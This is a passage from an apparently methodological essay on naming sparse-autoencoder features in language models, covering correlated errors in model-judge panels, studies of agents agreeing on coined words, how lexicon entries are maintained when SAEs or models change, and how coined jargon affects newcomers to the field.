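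Choosing models from different developers may make their errors slightly less correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labeling, used 21 combinations of models and prompts, which were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Error correlations averaged 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, and each of the three most similar pairs consisted of models from different developers.

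Researchers can catch shared errors by comparing a panel's answers with the feature's activations, but they should still treat each text as one observation, whether the panelists are people or models. In up to 28% of the comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, a test that counted every vote separately found a significant difference, but a test that counted each item once did not. The 360 answers in the velm test therefore provide much less evidence than 360 independent ones would.

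*Lexical Consensus* (Vera, 2026) shows how agreement can arise without communication. Simple artificial agents learned to attach Lewis Carroll's invented words, such as "slithy" and "vorpal", to photographs. Each agent learned from different photographs, but all used the same fixed image network. The agents were unanimous on 93% of test images without feedback and 98% with it. Most of the agreement came from the shared network. Language models with similar training might likewise agree on "velm" for reasons that wouldn't help a person.

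Vera also found that some concepts were much easier to attach a word to than others. With five examples per word and three words to choose from, the agents were right 94% of the time when a word meant one category, such as frogs, 85% when it covered two similar categories, and 53% when it covered two very different ones. Guessing would give 33%. In a further experiment, accuracy depended on how close together the network placed two categories, not on how related they were in meaning.

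This could be a problem for velm, which joins music, law and computer code. These subjects may be close together inside a language model but far apart for people, so a model could learn the word from examples that leave people confused. The result also depends on the model tested. When Hewitt and colleagues put ten training examples of a new word in the prompt, Gemini-2.5-Pro picked up the concept fairly well and Gemma-3-4B did much worse. Models may even respond reliably to words that people would misread, such as "lack" for short answers.

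Models could also propose names, but their choices depend heavily on the instructions. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) simulated online communities in which four copies of a model discussed a situation that had given rise to a real Korean word. In tests on three models, the communities settled on a new name in only 8% to 24% of sessions when they simply talked. Adding a realistic social setting and a neutral sentence listing ways to form words raised this to between 88% and 94%. With that sentence, 32% of the names were abbreviations, compared with 18% of the human words for the same situations. When the sentence mentioned only shortening, 44% were. A panel leader should therefore avoid suggesting what kind of name to choose, although the study didn't test whether people are as easily influenced.

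Language models are most useful before and after the human trial. Beforehand, they can write near misses, find unclear references, and screen draft definitions. Once people have shown they understand a term, models can apply it to large collections of text, with regular checks against the feature's activity. They can't replace the second panel, because it tests whether people can learn the word.

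### When the dictionary or the model changes

An entry will need maintenance because developers retrain SAEs and replace models. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) compared SAEs of different sizes on a model of molecules. In the first layer, more than 80% of the smaller SAE's features had a close match (a cosine above 0.9) in an SAE twice the size. In other layers, 55% to 65% did. If language models behave similarly, changing the SAE once might leave 20 to 45 terms in a 100-term lexicon without a close match. Some of these would still match at the looser threshold of 0.7.

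The burden could shrink if SAEs became more reproducible. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that older dictionary learning methods often recover the same dictionary every time, both in theory and in practice.

When a new SAE replaces the old one, the researchers run velm's reference and test texts through it. What happens next depends on what they find:

- If one latent matches, they add its identifier and publish version 1.1.
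- If two latents now share the work, they check whether the term should be split. A split changes what the word means, so it would need a new major version, 2.0.
- If nothing matches, the entry remains valid for the old SAE and carries a note that the new one has no equivalent.

A new model requires more work, because directions in two models aren't directly comparable. The researchers can look for a latent that fires on the same texts and then measure its effects again. They don't have to reconvene the panel right away, because the old answers still show how people use "velm" and can be compared with the new latent's activity. If kappa stays above 0.60, the word may still apply, but the researchers would need new near misses, since the latent may have different neighbors in the new model.

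The coffee researchers also renamed a few terms so that both panelists and outside coffee experts could interpret them easily. Researchers who rename a feature should keep the old name in the record and never give it to another feature, or older papers will become misleading.

### Do coined names make the field harder to enter?

Interpretability already has plenty of jargon, and a newcomer who has to learn "velm" and 50 similar words before reading a paper may give up. Coined words can also make ordinary findings look profound, and they favor insiders.

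Familiar names can mislead newcomers, though, whereas "velm" at least shows them that there is something to look up. Results from Kim and colleagues hint that old words are harder to correct. They asked 13 commercial models how Korean words had been formed, with and without a definition. The definition raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points for words newer than the model's training data but by only 3.3 points for older words. This is weak evidence about how people learn meanings, because the study tested how models analyze word structure.

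The form of the name also matters. Given only the word, the same models defined 37% of institutional terms but only 27% of colloquial terms. Most of the institutional terms were phrases with meaningful parts, while half of the colloquial terms were blends or abbreviations. A name with meaningful parts, such as "hindsight change", would probably be easier to guess than "velm". But readers would also be more likely to rely on the guess, which is how "revised expectation" failed.

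The best compromise is to coin few words and explain them wherever they appear. A paper should give the short gloss and one example at first use, with a link to the full entry. This would also help models. For words newer than their training data, the commercial models gave a correct definition 11% of the time from the word alone and 31% of the time after seeing it in one sentence. If a coined name still confuses readers despite this explanation, the researchers should rename the feature, even if its original panel understood the word perfectly.
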